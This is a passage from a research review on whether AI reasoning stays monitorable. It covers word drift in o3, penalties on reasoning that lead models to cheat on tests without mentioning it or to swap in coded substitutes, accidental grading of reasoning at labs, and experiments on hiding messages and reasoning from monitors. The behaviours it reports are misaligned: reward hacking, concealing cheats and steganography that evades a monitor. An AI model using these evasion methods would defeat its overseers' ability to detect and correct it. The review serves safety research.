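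The test has other weaknesses. A guess from half a chain of thought depends on how early the writer reaches the important calculation, as well as how clear the writing is. The supervised models had learned to imitate GSM8K's solutions, a style the chat models may already have known. Sullivan and Koller partly follow the work of Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), who warn in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that a passage can make sense line by line and still skip a step that only a stronger model could fill in. They also note that researchers define legibility inconsistently, and some ask whether a weak checker can refute a bad answer rather than whether a reader can follow the text.

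Sullivan and Koller's printed examples are much milder than a reader might expect from the numbers. In one problem, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer who charges $100, less a 30% discount. After reinforcement learning, Llama wrote that "The cost of the dog is $100", took off the discount and correctly concluded that the grooming cost $70. A reader who took the text literally would think the man had paid $100 for the dog. In another problem, Llama wrote "2 - 25 = 23" where it meant 25 minus 2. But Gemma wrote "10 - 15 = 5" after supervised training, so such slips aren't unique to reinforcement learning.

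### New behaviour and sharpened old behaviour

Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference between the models to what each one had to learn. Before training, none of the three stopped after answering a question. They invented further questions and answered those too, so the last answer in the output was often an answer to the wrong question. Qwen's first answer was correct 41% of the time and its last answer 20%. Much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Other researchers call this sharpening, because the training makes a model do more reliably what it could already do.

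Llama and Gemma had few correct answers for training to reinforce, so they had to develop new ways of working. Sullivan and Koller argue that a model searching for new behaviour will also produce new ways of writing, and that rewarding only the answer does nothing to remove them. If so, drift should be worst on the hardest new tasks, which developers most want to train on.

The results fit this account but don't test it very well. Only one of the three models, Qwen, mainly sharpened old behaviour, and it differs from the other two in many other ways, including its pretraining data. A stronger test would train the same model on one task it can nearly do already and one it can't do at all.

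The last two rows of the table compare runs that differed only in their random seed. For Llama and Gemma, runs trained by reinforcement learning were less intelligible to each other than supervised runs were. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. They warn that a model trained on the same data as another can't be relied on to monitor it.

This comparison favours the supervised runs because they all learned to imitate the same solutions, which gave them a common style to converge on. A more direct test would be whether a run interprets its own reasoning better than its siblings' reasoning. Even so, the warning seems sensible, because a sibling model hasn't learned to interpret habits that it didn't pick up itself.

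### The vocabulary of o3

The best-documented drift in a large model is in o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI compared how often each word appears in o3's reasoning and on the web. According to their figures, which 1a3orn reproduces, "marinade" appeared 8,344 times as often in o3's reasoning about science questions as it does on the web.

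o3 also used "disclaim", "illusions", "vantage" and "craft" much more as training went on. In a podcast interview summarised by 凤凰网科技, Schoen estimated that such words were close to their English meaning about a third of the time and otherwise too vague to pin down. "Craft" was one of the clearer ones, and the model used it to mean turning private reasoning into a message for the user, as in "let's craft message to final". It also used a capitalised "Myself" for the particular copy of the model that was running.

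OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, tracks several words through o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. "Metagaming" here means reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model when the task itself doesn't mention this. Early on, o3 rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and more often to refer to a grader or overseer outside the scenario.

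Some of the increase probably reflects a change in what o3 was writing about. Over the same period, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, so it had more reason to mention overseers. The change in what the words referred to is therefore better evidence of drift than their more frequent use.

These subtler changes are a bigger problem for a monitor than "marinade" is. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read extensively by hand to notice that "scoreboard" and "aggregator" had taken on new meanings, because the sentences around them looked normal. A monitor has no obvious reason to flag such sentences. By contrast, "disclaim" and "illusions" tended to appear in obviously broken text, which a monitor can easily flag for a person to read.

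One of these words, "Redwood", may already have misled expert readers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that GPT-5 sometimes correctly identified that it was being tested but wrongly named Redwood Research, an AI safety group, as the tester. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that GPT-5 may not have misidentified the tester if it used "Redwood" as the o3 checkpoints did. Those checkpoints used the word for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, and wrote it more often than "OpenAI".

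### Do the strange words do anything?

Researchers agree that o3's vocabulary was unusual but disagree about what the words were for. Sullivan and Koller report that Jose (2025) found nonsensical passages inside otherwise valid reasoning from several leading models, and that removing them considerably reduced performance. Sullivan and Koller conclude that the text was useful to the models and therefore legible to them, even if people couldn't read it.

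Jose gave a more cautious interpretation in a comment under 1a3orn's essay shortly before the paper came out. Jose thought the strange tokens probably weren't part of the reasoning in the usual sense, but might still help by giving the model extra forward passes in which to compute. Jose also pointed out that removing the tokens leaves the model with text unlike anything it would normally write. That could lower performance even if the tokens meant nothing, so deleting them can't settle whether they had a meaning.

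1a3orn sets out six possible explanations and what each would predict. The explanations can overlap. For example, a word might begin as an accident and become useful later.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model has found a more efficient language | Removing the words hurts performance a great deal | Jose's deletions hurt, but could do so for other reasons |
| The words are leftovers, reinforced by accident | Removing them costs little or nothing | Jose's deletions count against this in its simplest form |
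| Filler helps the model break out of a rut | Odd words come in large blocks, less often in models with tools | Some of o3's do come in blocks |
| The model is hiding its reasoning | Odd words increase when someone is likely to be checking | "Marinade" was slightly less common in alignment tests |
| The language drifts at random | Keeping the language normal costs nothing | DeepSeek reported a slight cost |
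| Learned habits clash on unusual questions | No large increase over training | o3's vocabulary grew during training |

The evidence against deliberate hiding is fairly good. In the alignment tests, o3 used "marinade" 6,943 times as often as it appears in ordinary text. The ratio was higher, at 8,344, on science questions, where o3 had little to hide. This comparison covers only one word, and the argument would be weaker for "watchers", which o3 used specifically when it was thinking about oversight.

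There isn't much sign of a more efficient language either. 1a3orn quotes a passage in which o3 repeats "overshadows", "illusion" and "disclaim" more than ten times, and it is hard to see what that would save. Abbreviations may even use more tokens than the full words. Late in a long chain of thought, DeepSeek V3.2 may shorten "Dog", which is one token, to "Dg", which is two. This looks more like an imitation of human note-taking than a code designed to save space.

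Meta's report on the coding model CWM, which Schoen quotes in the same discussion, gives some direct support for accidental reinforcement. Meta says that gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in training, but can increase again later when a few attempts containing it happen to succeed, especially on long software tasks. Schoen and Jose both think that strange tokens can start like this and then become useful to the model in some unusual way.

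Schoen has since argued that o3's new word meanings and its long repetitive loops had different causes. Words such as "watchers" took on new meanings during capabilities training, but the text stayed reasonably coherent. The loops seem to have come mostly from the later safety training, which included supervised training on the reasoning text itself. If that is right, the kind of training that is supposed to limit drift under the theorems made o3's reasoning less readable. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, whose limit can be very large, but it does show that the limit may offer little protection in practice.

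The two accounts also have different consequences for monitoring. If the repeated words are meaningless, a monitor can skip them with little loss, but it can't skip "scoreboard" once the model uses that word for the system grading it. A developer who removed the repetition might therefore make the text look more normal without removing the changed meanings.

The larger disagreement is over whether o3 was typical. Sceptics note that models from other developers, some more capable than o3, write reasoning much closer to ordinary English. They suspect that o3's reasoning was already unclear when reinforcement learning began, and that a model that starts with clear reasoning will mostly keep it. Schoen replies that outsiders don't know what those developers did to their models' reasoning. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 on readable examples because R1-Zero's reasoning had been hard to read.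 A clear chain of thought could therefore mean that drift is rare, or that the developer corrected it.

Outsiders can't resolve this by reading more transcripts, because both sides can explain both clear and strange text. A developer could help by training a model with readable reasoning for a long time on final answers alone, then publishing what happened to its vocabulary. The experiment on school arithmetic was a small version of this, and its models wrote clumsy but understandable English. Those models were tiny and trained only briefly, so the result is weak evidence of what months of training might do to a large one.

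### What is known of 2026 models

There is much less evidence about newer models, partly because developers usually hide the full reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that metagaming has also increased in OpenAI's more recent training runs, but they give detailed word counts only for o3. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Panfilov and colleagues (2026), who extracted hidden reasoning from commercial models and found unreadable passages in it.

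Models sometimes mix languages in their reasoning. When Apollo tested GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model from early 2026, 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in context, so a monitor that knows several languages could probably follow them. They were more common when the model was stuck in repetitive loops.

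Users have also noticed changes in the text models write for them. Sullivan and Koller mention "Claudish", a nickname for the style of Anthropic's Claude models, and give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, found that leading models overuse several constructions that slow readers down, including rare word sequences and nouns turned into verbs. The effect varied between models and was smaller in essays than in conversations.

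According to *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026), Clark and colleagues blame the decline in readability on training for mathematics, code and reasoning, which favours dense text over successful communication. This is close to the argument about final answers, but the evidence comes from replies to users, which developers usually train for style. The study shows that recent models can be hard to read, but not that their words have changed meaning, since a dense sentence can use every word in its normal sense.

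The most detailed published record of changing word meanings in a leading model is still the one for o3, which is more than a year old. Two of the main studies of monitorability from late 2026 don't add newer evidence of such changes. Pachocki and colleagues measured reasoning without a chain of thought and control over what the model writes, but neither measure would detect a change in a word's meaning. Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected, but this finding is about oversight more broadly.

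## Penalising words teaches models to substitute others

When training rewards only final answers, a model's wording can drift without any deliberate pressure from developers. Sometimes developers do apply pressure. If a model writes that it plans to cheat, an obvious remedy is to lower its reward whenever it writes such things. The developer wants to stop the cheating, but the penalty applies to the text, so the model can avoid it by not cheating, by cheating without writing about it, or by cheating and describing it in other words.

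### Training against a monitor that worked

OpenAI ran the first experiment to show this, in the full study behind the "Let's hack" example. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes how what was then the company's most advanced reasoning model behaved while training on coding tasks. The model found two ways to pass the tests without solving the tasks. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped the tests. Both spread to nearly every training environment.

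The researchers could find both cheats afterwards by searching for telltale strings of code, so they had a reliable record to score monitors against. A GPT-4o monitor caught 95% of the cheats when it saw the model's reasoning and actions, but only 60% when it saw just the actions. The gap was wider for the early exit, which it caught 93% of the time with the reasoning and 40% without. GPT-4o achieved this despite being much weaker at programming than the model it was checking.

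To test whether a monitor this good would be a useful training signal, Baker and colleagues trained a different, less advanced model on tasks where it could easily cheat by editing the tests, although the prompt told it not to. A solution counted as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. The GPT-4o monitor now read only the model's reasoning.

When the reward depended on the tests alone, the model cheated increasingly often and wrote about it openly in its reasoning. Halfway through training, the monitor was catching almost every case. In another run, the model earned its reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor didn't flag its reasoning. It wrote more honest solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one printed example, the model considers several fixes and names some files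 to inspect, all in ordinary English, then edits a test so that it passes trivially.

Baker and colleagues point out that such simple cheating worked only because the monitor couldn't see the actions. Editing a test also takes little planning. A more complicated cheat might be hard to carry out without reasoning about it in the text.

The researchers compared a model trained with the penalty to one trained without it, using the monitor afterwards to discard the second model's flagged solutions, with up to 32 attempts per task. Early in training, the penalised model produced more real solutions than the other and no more undetected cheats. About a quarter of the way through, its undetected cheats began to rise quickly, while the other model's stayed low.

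A developer who could see that turning point could stop there and keep the gains. Baker and colleagues saw it because they had built tasks where they could detect cheating without the monitor. On most real tasks a developer has no such check, and the monitor raises fewer flags whether the model stops cheating or starts hiding the cheating.

### Why the penalty can pay for concealment

A simplified version of this reward shows the problem. Suppose cheating always passes the tests and an honest attempt passes with probability s. The monitor catches a cheat with probability d, and a flagged attempt earns nothing. Cheating then earns 1 − d on average and honest work earns s, so training favours cheating whenever

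1 − d > s

If the monitor catches 95% of cheats, cheating earns more reward on average than honest work on any task that the model would solve honestly less than 5% of the time. Honest work earns more on easier tasks, which may be why the penalised model improved but also kept cheating. Training then lowers the detection rate d, because only the cheating attempts that the monitor misses earn a reward, so those become more common. Once d has fallen to 30%, cheating earns more on every task that the model would solve honestly less than 70% of the time.

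*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) makes this argument for agents in general. It concludes that more training can make an agent better at evading its monitor, and that improving the monitor helps but leaves the incentive to evade it in place. Separate training in good behaviour may not be enough either, if the agent can tell that training apart from its ordinary tasks. This analysis of incentives covers what the reward favours, but not whether a particular training run will produce that behaviour.

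Baker and colleagues' model seems to have hidden its intent by leaving it out of its reasoning. Skaf and colleagues noted that nobody had yet shown a penalised model hiding information that its reasoning still had to include, and they designed their experiments to look for this.

### A penalty on listed words

They chose tasks on which written reasoning helps a lot, then banned the words that would normally carry it. The reward was

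r = r_task − p

For multiplication and coin flips, r_task was 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format. The penalty was

p = 1 − e^(−kn)

where n is the number of banned strings in the reasoning (strings banned later counted slightly less) and k sets how steeply the penalty rises. The penalty can't exceed 1, and removing the last few banned strings saves the most. A model could also avoid the penalty by writing almost nothing, so the researchers subtracted 2 points from any response of 30 tokens or fewer.

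For the coin task, k was 0.075. With a count of 10, the penalty is 0.53, so a correct answer reached in plain words earns 0.47. A model that avoids the banned words and guesses is right half the time and earns 0.55 on average, which is more than plain reasoning earns. A model that reasons correctly in substitute words earns the full 1, about twice as much as either.

The penalties began only after a few training steps and came in stages, because the researchers thought a model would find a substitute more easily once it could already do the task. They ran three separate experiments:

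| Task | Banned | What the model wrote instead | Direct test that the substitutes were load-bearing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two numbers | Signs and words for multiplication | Other signs and words for multiplication | No |
| Track a coin through a series of flips | "Heads", "tails" and shorter forms | Arbitrary letters | Yes |
| Answer questions about what characters in a story believe | The characters' names | Initials, nicknames, general nouns and others | No |

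### Synonyms, letters and stand-ins

The multiplication task used a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. When the researchers banned the asterisk, the model wrote "times". When they banned seven strings, including "times", it used a typesetting command for a multiplication dot. They then asked a language model for synonyms and banned about 70 strings, and the small model switched to a character that looks like an asterisk but that computers store differently. A person would read all of these as multiplication. The model seems to prefer a substitute that already has the right meaning when it has a choice.

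The same small model had less to choose from in the coin task. In the successful runs, it replaced "heads" and "tails" with R and L, S and D, or P and D. Skaf and colleagues treat these letters as unrelated to the words they replaced, but D and P may have come from "different" and "previous" in the prompts, which describe a flip as landing on "a different side to previous".

In the story task, a model with 7 billion parameters answered questions that are hard to reason about without naming anyone, such as where one character thinks another will look for a briefcase. The researchers used some names only in the test stories. As training went on, the model wrote fewer names in both the training and test stories, and stand-ins appeared in both almost as soon as the penalty began. The model had therefore learned to avoid names in general, rather than just memorising a replacement for each banned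 name.

It is less clear whether the model had learned a general code. The researchers sorted the substitutes by hand, and some of what the paper counts as encoding looks more like damage to the reasoning. In one example from an early run, both Julia and Joshua become "j", so the letter alone doesn't show which of them is meant. In another, the model decides that "Sharon" in the question must be a typing error for "Samuel".

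Average scores stayed roughly constant, but the model could already do the task reasonably well before training, so this is weak evidence of whether it used the stand-ins. The timing is better evidence, because scores dipped when names had almost disappeared, then recovered as the stand-ins became common.

A prompt can easily supply a code by accident. In the early runs, the researchers tried to standardise the final answers by asking for them in lower case, but the model began to write the characters' names in lower case too, which the word list didn't match. The researchers removed the instruction from later prompts.

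### Testing whether the letters did any work

Skaf and colleagues tested the coin letters with 320 prompts, writing the start of the model's reasoning themselves and letting the model continue.

| Text inserted at the start of the reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% |
| "Flip 1:" | 98% |
| "Flip 1: R" | 56% |
| "Flip 1: L" | 55% |

The second row shows that inserting text did no harm in itself. A fixed letter should be wrong for about half of the coins, and if the model builds on a wrong letter, every later state and the answer will be reversed. A model that relied completely on the letters would score about 50%, and one that ignored them would stay at 98%. The model scored a few points above 50%, close to what complete reliance would give. The difference could be chance, or the model may occasionally have overruled a wrong letter. The researchers also read the outputs and found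 that the model carried on from the inserted letter as if it had worked it out itself.

This is good evidence that the trained model relied on the letters to track the coin, though not that it couldn't have learned to track it without them. The paper reports no equivalent test for the other two tasks, so its claim that the reasoning kept working under new names is best supported for the coin task.

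### How easily training finds a code

Only one of the three final coin runs, which differed in their random seed, reached the maximum reward within six hours. The multiplication runs took one to two hours. The researchers had already adjusted the training to make the model try more varied text.

Two further experiments suggest that the coin code was hard to find because training can only reinforce what the model happens to write. The reward favoured a code in every run, but the model learned one faster and more reliably when the prompt told it to use "Sun" and "Moon" for the two sides. It also learned faster when the researchers added ready-made coded solutions to the training batches, and the more they added (up to 10% of a batch), the faster it learned.

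Skaf and colleagues call this weak but promising evidence that current models have trouble finding strict codes on their own. The evidence is weak partly because it comes from a very small model trained for a few hours. A larger model knows far more about ciphers and abbreviations and might try one sooner. The difficulty also disappears once something suggests a substitute, as the lower-case instruction did.

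### A word list is an easy opponent

These codes would fool almost nobody. A capable language model could decode the coin letters, and anyone can understand "times". Skaf and colleagues accept that a word list is far simpler than the monitors a developer would probably use in training. They chose it because it leaves no doubt about whether the model has evaded the monitor, and because the resulting codes are easy to study. They suggest trying trained classifiers as monitors next, as a step between word lists and language models.

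Their answer to the objection is that even an unimportant penalty, such as one for swearing in the reasoning, might teach the model a general way of disguising whatever its overseers dislike. The model might later apply it to reasoning about something dangerous.

The experiments support only a small part of this. The story model switched from penalised names to unpenalised ones, within one task and one clearly defined class of words. Going from swear words to a plan for sabotage would be a much bigger step, which Skaf and colleagues leave to future work. They also say that nobody understands what determines how far such a habit spreads, so a developer can't rule out that step.

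The objection holds for these codes, but they may be simple only because the monitor just checked a word list. Once the model avoided the listed words, the reward gave it no reason to develop a subtler code, whereas a stronger monitor would. Baker and colleagues trained against a language model monitor, and their model stopped stating its intent instead of inventing a code. But their model needed very little reasoning to edit a test, while the coin model did better when it wrote out its steps, so their result doesn't settle whether a stronger monitor would lead to subtler codes.

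Neither study combined a capable monitor with a task that the model couldn't do without writing out its reasoning. In that setting, the model would have to behave well, fail the task, or find a code that the monitor can't follow, and these experiments give little evidence about which would happen.

### Google's accidental penalty

More recent evidence comes from a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (collecting the reward without doing the intended work) was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the run, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

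During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in hacking-related words.

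If the 26% applies to the number of hacks, then every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Use of the vocabulary fell much more sharply, so the model probably also used fewer such words when it did mention a hack. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by about a quarter.

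This shows the model leaving more of its hacks out of its reasoning rather than disguising them, as nothing in the figures suggests that it planned them in other words. When a hack is left out, a monitor that reads only the reasoning has nothing to decode, but one that also sees the actions can still examine the hacked solution.

### How developers treat grading of reasoning

Baker and colleagues recommend accepting a "monitorability tax", meaning a somewhat less capable or more expensive model, rather than training against the chain of thought. If the reasoning isn't fit to show to users, a separate model can summarise it, so the developer doesn't have to train the original model to make its reasoning presentable.

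In their position paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. According to the technology news site TNW (2026), the requests included publishing the results of standard tests and weighing monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Google now cites its accidental run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI also tries to avoid direct pressure on reasoning, and *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reports the company's position that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor for other reasons. Anthropic has relied less on monitoring the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says that this monitoring played little part in the company's risk report, and that preserving it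 wasn't a top priority.

Even companies that want to avoid this pressure have struggled to do so. Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning to the system that set the reward in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research praised OpenAI at the time for apparently preventing this. OpenAI then built an automatic detector, scanned its earlier training runs and found that some of its graders had also received the reasoning.

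OpenAI concluded that the effect was probably small. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's two main arguments: that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and that the models' results on the *Monitoring Monitorability* evaluations stayed fairly constant. The reviewer mostly agrees, and estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

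There could still be a rare effect that neither measurement would pick up. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. If the model mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of those attempts, and the grader marked down only the ones that did, about 15 attempts in a million would have been penalised, far too few to noticeably change an average. But the training run was so large that the model might still have learned to stop mentioning such goals. The reviewer puts the probability of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3%.

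OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, and found no substantial change in the properties it measured. Nearly all of these experiments used more samples than the accident had affected. The reviewer worries that rare remarks about bad goals may disappear faster than those properties change. Even then, the reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action as the model took it. The developer would mainly lose an early sign that something was wrong with the model.

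Some developers of open models shape the reasoning on purpose. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT* describes one training process in which the helpfulness reward model receives only the output, while the harmlessness reward model also receives the reasoning. For Qwen3, Alibaba removed examples that showed signs of guesswork before training the model on the rest. Selecting examples is milder than penalising words, but it also teaches the model what its reasoning should look like.

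Training can change a model's reasoning even if developers keep a promise not to grade it. Baker and colleagues list several indirect pressures. If developers repair a training environment whenever the monitor flags a cheat, the cheats it misses keep earning rewards. A length penalty can lead the model to leave steps out of its written reasoning. Redwood Research's reviewer adds that a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit that model's habits, and that training on outputs alone can change the reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* tests the second effect by penalising a word only in the model's answers. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows.

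For these reasons, the reviewer thinks it would be a mistake for companies or activists to focus too much on preventing accidental grading. Training that targets the reasoning also does not have to damage it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models, without using a monitor, for reasoning that was informative about their own output. This made the reasoning easier to monitor, even in a model that had earlier been trained against a monitor.

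## Whether models can compute in a code or only pass messages in one

Steganographic reasoning, in which a model hides its work on a problem in innocent-looking text, would be much harder to catch than the simple substitutions that models learn under a word penalty. Researchers have repeatedly shown that models can hide a known message in such text, but there is far less evidence that they can reason in it. One of the main arguments for trusting chain-of-thought monitoring depends on this difference.

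### An argument from missing reasoning

Schulz set out this argument in 2025 as part of a plan for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The easiest safety case shows that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm. Once a model has that ability, the developer has to argue that safeguards would stop it or that it wouldn't choose to do harm. Monitoring could support either argument, by catching dangerous reasoning during use or by looking for it in tests before release.

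Both uses treat the absence of a thought from the text as evidence that the model isn't having it. In general this is a poor inference. Models leave out considerations that affected their answers, and they sometimes write justifications after the fact. Schulz therefore relies on a distinction that Emmons and colleagues drew in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), between text that a model needs in order to reach a result and text that only rationalises one. Suppose the danger is that a model copies itself to an outside server. The argument then has two premises:

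1. The model can't do this without written reasoning.
2. If the model writes reasoning that would let it do this, the monitor will recognise it.

If both are true and the monitor finds nothing, the model isn't escaping, even if the text is padded or misleading in other respects.

Hidden messages contradict neither premise, but steganographic reasoning would make the second one false. The argument covers only one danger at a time, and Schulz notes that any route to catastrophe that does not depend on readable reasoning needs a separate safety case.

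### What a model can do without writing

The first premise has some mathematical support. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that a model can carry out between one readable point and the next. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, which has 27 billion parameters, they calculate an upper bound of

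11,322 + 20·log₂ T

where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the maximum length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the text adds only 20 operations, so a longer prompt gives the model very little extra room for consecutive steps. The true depth may be much lower, because the same calculation might be possible in fewer steps, and the bound doesn't show what the model has learned to do with its depth.

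The bound also assumes that people can read each token. If they can't, a hidden calculation can continue from one token to the next, and with 1,000 unreadable tokens it could be around a thousand times as long. A model that learned to disguise its reasoning would therefore also avoid the limit on unwritten thinking.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a fixed rule for which points count as readable. A developer can apply it before training starts, using only the architecture, the training plan and the intended deployment. But ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change which points count, so the score would stay the same even if the model learned a code during training.

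Testing the first premise on a model means running the usual tests of dangerous abilities with the chain of thought switched off. Schulz says this can overestimate what the model can do without a chain of thought if it reasons in its reply instead, and underestimate it if the model deliberately underperforms or the tester doesn't provide meaningless filler text, which some models can use to compute.

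The answer also changes from one model to the next. 凤凰网科技 reported that UK AISI's tests found a jump in the mathematics models can do without writing out their steps, so results from last year's models can't be carried over to newer ones. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up, though they call their two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability.

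### Testing for disguised reasoning

For the second premise, Schulz recommends testing whether the model can evade the monitor when given a lot of help. The help ranges from an explanation of the monitoring, through suggested strategies and private space for planning, to reinforcement learning against the monitor. For a monitor used in deployment, the developer should assume the model has every kind of help that a prompt can provide, because a widely used model will eventually read about encoding methods. A monitor used only in tests before release can be held to a lower standard, since the developer controls what the model reads during those tests.

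This leaves the question of how much training a model should have to withstand. Enough reinforcement learning can teach models to evade a monitor, so the developer has to estimate whether ordinary training applied comparable pressure. Schulz considers this an open problem. A model could also pretend that it can't encode its reasoning, or avoid trying the behaviour that training is meant to reinforce.

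### Three abilities

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel took up one part of the problem in September 2026, which was how hard steganographic reasoning is to learn. Models had already learned to hide messages under training against a monitor, and Skaf and colleagues had shown them learning an open code. It would be natural to take those results as a warning that hidden reasoning was next. Schulz and colleagues tested whether the inference holds by teaching models all three abilities in similar ways:

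| Ability | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Steganographic messaging | Hide values that the prompt supplies inside an ordinary answer |
| Encoded reasoning | Work out the values and write them in an odd but undisguised code |
| Steganographic reasoning | Work out the values and hide each one inside an ordinary answer |

They switched off the models' chain of thought and had them do all this in the reply, so that any difficulty the models had controlling what their chain of thought looks like would not affect the results.

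The hidden problems required tracking something over a series of steps. One was a running total that wraps round, as on a clock with two or three hours. A transformer can track such totals silently, as it can track the coin. Another was a shell game, in which a ball starts under one of five cups and a series of moves rearranges the cups. Mathematicians have strong reasons to think that no transformer of fixed depth can follow this game silently for an unlimited number of moves. It may still be able to follow ten moves, the number used in the prompting experiments.

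Most of the schemes encoded information in the text's formatting without changing its meaning. The monitor, GPT-5-mini, flagged at least 85% of answers with conspicuous insertions as suspicious, and at most 6% of ordinary answers, but it missed most of the formatting schemes. It hadn't been told what the schemes were, and Schulz and colleagues say that a monitor given a description could decode them directly.

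The baseline was each model's score on the same problem with no written reasoning, and the ceiling was its score with a normal chain of thought.

### Teaching by instruction and example

The first method was to describe a scheme in the prompt and show worked examples. The tests covered eight models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude models often refused and were left out of most of these tests.

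Several models could accurately hide a message they were given without arousing suspicion. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for instance, got 87% of the values right under one scheme, with an average suspicion score of 1.2 out of 10. When the models had to work out the values themselves, essentially none was both accurate and inconspicuous. They typically encoded the first few values correctly and then did no better than chance.

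Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those first steps silently and then wrote them down, which is only passing messages. To get further, a model would have to read back its own hidden values and continue from them.

The final answers support this. On the shell game, no model scored higher with hidden reasoning than with no written reasoning, although GPT-5.5 improved when it could use an undisguised code. GPT-5.5 could pass messages from a description alone and learned the undisguised code after a few examples, but even five examples didn't improve its hidden reasoning. The one apparent gain was on the easier running-total task, where GPT-5.5 got all 49 of its inconspicuous answers right, compared with 45 of 50 with no written reasoning. This is weak evidence, given how little room there was for improvement and how many comparisons were made.

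### Teaching by reward

The second method was reinforcement learning on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. The model had to track a two-state total over five steps. The reward was the share of values a program could decode from the answer, reduced by up to 90% if the monitor rated the text as suspicious.

The model learned the open code almost at once and learned to pass messages within about 100 training steps, both nearly perfectly. Its hidden reasoning had reached only 69% by the last test, after 760 steps. Even that figure overstates its ability, because it was close to chance from the third value onwards. A model that encoded the first two values correctly and guessed the other three would average 70%.

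The need to look innocent doesn't explain the gap, because the messaging run faced the same monitor and the same reduction. An unsuitable scheme is a more plausible explanation, so the researchers also let the model design its own. The model then reached 98% with an open code and 99% with messages, but with hidden reasoning it stayed between 54% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Teaching by imitation

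With supervised fine-tuning, a model doesn't have to find the right behaviour by chance before training can reinforce it. Schulz and colleagues trained six open models this way and counted the training steps each needed to encode 95% of the values correctly. All six learned the open code within 200 steps.

| Model | Running total: messages | Running total: hidden reasoning | Shell game: messages | Shell game: hidden reasoning |
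|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not in 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not in 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not in 21,000 | 1,900 | Not in 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not in 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Models learned hidden reasoning in six of the eleven cases, taking between 2.4 and 20 times as many steps as they took to learn messaging. In the other five, they didn't learn it within the time allowed.

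Some of those failures might have become successes with more training. Two of the runs stopped after only twice the steps that messaging had needed, and the other three after about ten times. Qwen needed 20 times as many steps for the running total as for messaging, so it would also have counted as a failure if its training had stopped at either point.

Qwen's success also came suddenly. It didn't get a single complete sequence right until step 4,300, and its accuracy on complete sequences was below 10% at around step 9,500. That accuracy then passed 90% within about 900 more steps. A developer who tested for complete hidden calculations at step 4,000 would have found no sign of the ability, although accuracy on individual values was slowly rising.

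### Checking that a model uses its hidden text

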